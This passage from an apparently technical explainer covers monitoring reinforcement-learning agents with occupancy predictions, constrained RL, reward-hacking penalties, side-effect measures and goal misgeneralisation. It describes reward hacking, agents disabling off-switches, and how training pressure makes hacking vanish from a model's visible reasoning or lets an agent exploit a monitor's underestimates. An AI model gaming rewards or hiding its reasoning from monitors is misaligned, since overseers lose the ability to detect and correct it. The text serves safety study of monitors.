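The bound allows for the worst case, a single brief visit at the last moment. If X is a trap that the agent can never leave, entering it adds 1/(1 − γ) times as much occupancy as a brief visit, and the bound falls from 0.27% to 0.0027%. A high reading guarantees less than a low one. Occupancy in any run is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the chance of ever entering X is at least (1 − γ)M(s, X). With γ = 0.9, a reading of 0.9 guarantees only that the chance of a visit is at least 9%, so some alarms will come from a small chance of a long stay.

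This holds only if the prediction is accurate, and a larger γ makes accuracy harder to achieve. If the learned table violates the relation M = I + γTM by up to δ in each entry, the error in M can reach δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the true occupancy could be 0.011 when the table gives 0.001. The limit for 100 steps would then be 3% instead of 0.27%.

### Predicting an agent from outside

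The predictions can also come from a separate network. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained one, called the ToMnet, to predict agents' successor representations from their behaviour alone. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and a second does the same for the current episode so far. A third part combines both with the present state to predict the agent's next action, the objects it will collect, and its normalised occupancy of every square for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

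The agents moved around 11 × 11 grids with walls and coloured objects. In the main test, some agents were blind, some saw only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The ToMnet trained on 120 agents and then had to predict 120 new ones. These came from only 30 newly trained networks, because Rabinowitz and colleagues made four agents out of each by changing which object it preferred. The average losses for the new agents were:

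| Information about the agent, besides the present state | Loss for next action | Loss for occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 2.53 |
| Current episode | 0.98 | 2.29 |
| Past episodes | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 2.04 |
| Both, but with another agent's past episodes | 1.69 | 3.19 |

Even a perfect observer would have an occupancy loss above zero, because the agents' visits are spread over several squares. In the last row, an observer with the wrong history did worse than one with no history, which should worry an overseer. Retraining an agent after recording it could make an observer's predictions worse in the same way.

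In another experiment, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for moving, so they usually went to the nearest object. When given an example of an agent taking a long path to one object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from anywhere, but its prediction was less certain if the agent had gone to the nearest object. This is the same inference as in the test with lobbies on the way to the vase.

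The ToMnet could also predict agents' mistakes. When agents reached a certain square, the other objects sometimes swapped places out of their sight. The ToMnet's input included the swap, but it still predicted that the agent would go back to where it had last seen its preferred object. It learned this even from training data without any swaps, although it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents. Such an observer might predict that the robot will walk into the room with the locked door.

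This early work used small grids that the observer could see completely. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later model, ToMnet+, that also infers agents' social relationships and predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy. Chung and colleagues' more recent predictor for Sokoban agents could also work without access to the agents' internals, but it predicted only a few steps ahead and didn't predict M.

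### When observer and agent disagree

An overseer can compare the robot's predictions with an observer's. If the robot's row for Start has 8.1 visits to Goal, but an observer who knows about the locked door predicts 0, the robot's row is probably out of date. If the robot predicts a visit to the Vase room and the observer doesn't, the observer's records may be from before the robot changed its route, in which case the robot's prediction would be an early warning of the visit.

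The most worrying case is a robot whose row has 0 for the Vase room when the observer predicts 0.9. The robot may be mistaken about the building, the readout may be faulty, or training may have changed the readout without changing the behaviour. The disagreement doesn't identify the cause, but it is a good reason to remove the vase and let the robot run. Agreement is weaker evidence if both predictors learned from the same runs, because they will tend to miss the same events.

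### Constraints as part of the agent

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* presents SafeDSR, which stores cost weights w_c beside its reward weights. The predicted cost of an action is K(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w_c, and the agent takes the action with the highest

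Q(s, a) − λK(s, a)

The number λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. It rises after a run that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. For the vase-seeking robot, the vase route has a value of 9.9 and the Corridor 8.1. If each step in the Vase room has a cost of 1, the vase route has K = 0.9, so the robot switches to the Corridor once λ exceeds 2.

The experiments used mazes of one to three rooms, with a goal and some forbidden cells. Each step in a forbidden cell had a cost of 1, and the budget was 5 per run. The main measure was how often the agent reached the goal within this budget. In one room, SafeDSR achieved about 70%, while the best standard methods exceeded 80%. SafeDSR exceeded 60% in two rooms and 30% in three, which no other method did consistently. SafeDQN explored in the same way but learned rewards and costs together in one Q-network.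 It did much worse in the larger mazes, although with more training it could overtake SafeDSR in two rooms.

These results are encouraging for learning speed but not yet for safety. In three rooms, most runs may still have failed. A budget of 5 also allows several steps in a forbidden cell, even though one step may be enough to break a vase. The comparison favoured SafeDSR too, because the researchers tuned it for these mazes but used default settings for most of its competitors.

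The method's main attraction is that the designer can change the constraint later. The researchers trained an agent with forbidden cells in a diamond shape, then changed the shape to a large square or swapped the forbidden and permitted areas. Updating only the reward and cost weights moved many of the agent's paths away from the new forbidden cells. But the old constraint had kept the agent out of areas that were now permitted, so its features represented those areas poorly. Training the features beforehand on random positions helped, especially when the successor features were then retrained too.

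### Penalties for unfamiliar occupancy

Someone has to name the Vase room before a constraint can apply to it. Another approach is to penalise an agent for spending its time differently from a policy that people already trust. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan developed this idea in 2025 as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend.

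Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, summarise the approach and extend it. It treats the reward used in training as a proxy for the true reward. The two have a correlation of r on the states and actions that a reference policy visits, but may differ in any way elsewhere. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of

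χ² = Σ μ_ref(s) [μ(s)/μ_ref(s) − 1]²

μ and μ_ref are the normalised occupancies of the agent and the reference policy. The method compares state-action pairs, but this example uses only states. If the reference robot tosses a fair coin at Start, it spends 4.5% of its discounted time in the Vase room and 4.5% in the Corridor. A robot that always passes the vase spends 9% and 0% of its discounted time there, respectively, so χ² = 0.09. If the reference robot takes the vase route only once in 100 runs, χ² for the same robot rises to 8.9, and the penalty is about ten times as large. If the reference robot never enters the Vase room, the penalty is infinite.

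Liu and colleagues calculate how bad the true reward could be. First rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the new policy's average proxy reward is g, the unknown part can't average less than −√(χ² − g²). The improvement in true reward over the reference policy is therefore at least

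rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.6 and g = 1, this is 0.2 for χ² = 1.25 but −0.2 for χ² = 2. The second policy could be worse than the reference even though it earns more proxy reward.

Their method trains a policy to maximize this lower bound. They tested it on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and tomato watering, and on language-model training with a learned reward. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. The new policies had better worst-case rewards than the 2025 method and remained competitive on the true reward. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations, and the new policies usually had higher and steadier returns.

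A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An overseer can use it to see which feature weights would be worst for a policy, but this version lost some of its advantage when the test rewards included unseen features.

The method depends on estimating μ/μ_ref, which is hardest for states the reference policy rarely visits. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation had trained its estimator too little, and that its policies still entered such states. More training considerably reduced these visits. But when a policy visited states that the reference policy never did, Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case score and reported the time spent in those states separately. The published worst-case scores therefore omit the situations where the agent could do the most unexpected damage.

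Occupancy can also help decide when to ask people about the true reward. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses successor features to choose which recorded states a person should score. The method picks states whose reward is uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently seem valuable. With few scores, its agents performed nearly as well as agents with complete feedback. An overseer worried about harm might also want scores for states that could lead to accidents, whatever their apparent value.

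### Preserving what the agent could still do

Penalties for side effects usually depend on which options an action leaves open. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Their discounted measure of reachability is the first-occupancy value F for the policy that reaches a state fastest. If a robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so F for all those states falls to zero.

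Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020. The agent learns Q-values for several auxiliary goals, and each action carries a penalty proportional to the average of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

For example, one goal might give a reward of 1 for each step on which the vase is whole. With γ = 0.9, standing still at Start has a value of 10 under this goal. If entering the Vase room always breaks the vase, choosing that door has a value of 1, so the change is 9. For the Corridor door, the change is 0.

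The designer doesn't have to think of the vase, because auxiliary goals that assign random rewards to states will almost always reward a state with a whole vase differently from one with a broken vase. In small grid worlds, random goals were enough to stop agents from getting a box permanently stuck in a corner or disabling their off-switch. But the agent's description of the state must still include the vase, and the penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, which is a poor baseline for some agents, such as one driving a car.

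The agent's own M can't provide these Q-values, because they depend on the best policy for each auxiliary goal. A forward-backward representation could in principle provide them for many goals at once.

### Outcomes missing from the list or the data

A monitor can't respond to an outcome that no state or feature represents. Comparing its occupancy predictions with the agent's Q-values also won't reveal an error in the prediction for an unrewarded state. Penalties on unfamiliar occupancy and lost options help somewhat, since they work without a list of possible accidents.

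Rare events are harder to handle. If an overseer records 1,000 independent runs and none of them enters X, the estimated occupancy is 0, but the true chance per run could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the chance is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a visit. For part of its training data, SafeDSR samples experiences with unusual rewards or costs more often, which helps only if the agent has had at least one such experience. An overseer can add examples by placing the agent near X in a simulator or, as with the vase, by replacing the fragile object with a cheap copy.

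An effective constraint reduces the data about what it forbids. As the robot gets better at avoiding the Vase room, it has fewer recent visits from which to update its predictions there.

### New environments

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The *CoinRun* agent that ran past the coin is one example. Another agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. A third agent trained with few keys and many chests. Given plenty of keys, it collected more than it needed.

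Predictions can fail in the same way, independently of the policy. During training, the agent always reached the cheese and the corner together, so a network could predict visits to the cheese perfectly by predicting visits to the corner. In a new maze, it might predict a visit to the cheese while the agent heads elsewhere. For a monitor, this could be worse than having no prediction. Suppose the vase was always in the same room during training, and the feature meant to detect the vase detects that room instead. If someone moves the vase to the corridor, the monitor will send the robot past it.

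Checking each row against the next, as with belief maps, would expose the locked door as soon as the robot fails to get through. But the check can't detect the misplaced vase, because the feature and its predictions still agree. It is therefore better to move the vase between rooms during training and to test the monitor on layouts not used in training. Langosco and colleagues found that varying the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in *CoinRun*.

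### Pressure on the readout

A monitor's readings can also become less reliable when they are used in training. If training penalises a high predicted occupancy of X, the agent can become safer by visiting X less. But the network can also learn to predict fewer visits, which reduces the penalty without making the agent safer.

Google observed a similar effect with a language model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on the reasoning itself. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention of hacking rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible,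 mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect indicators that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. If so, a second source of information would be more valuable, but occupancy predictions would need protection from the same kind of pressure.

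Occupancy predictions have the advantage that an overseer can compare them with recorded visits. The designer can also train them only to match visits, keeping the penalty out of that training. SafeDSR does something close to this by using λ only to choose actions, not to train ψ.

An agent that chooses the action with the lowest predicted occupancy will still tend to choose one whose occupancy is underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true occupancy of 0.1, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 0.02 on average, so the agent will usually get under a threshold of 0.05 without being any safer. A second predictor, trained on different runs and never used to train the agent or choose its actions, would predict 0.1 on average for the chosen action.
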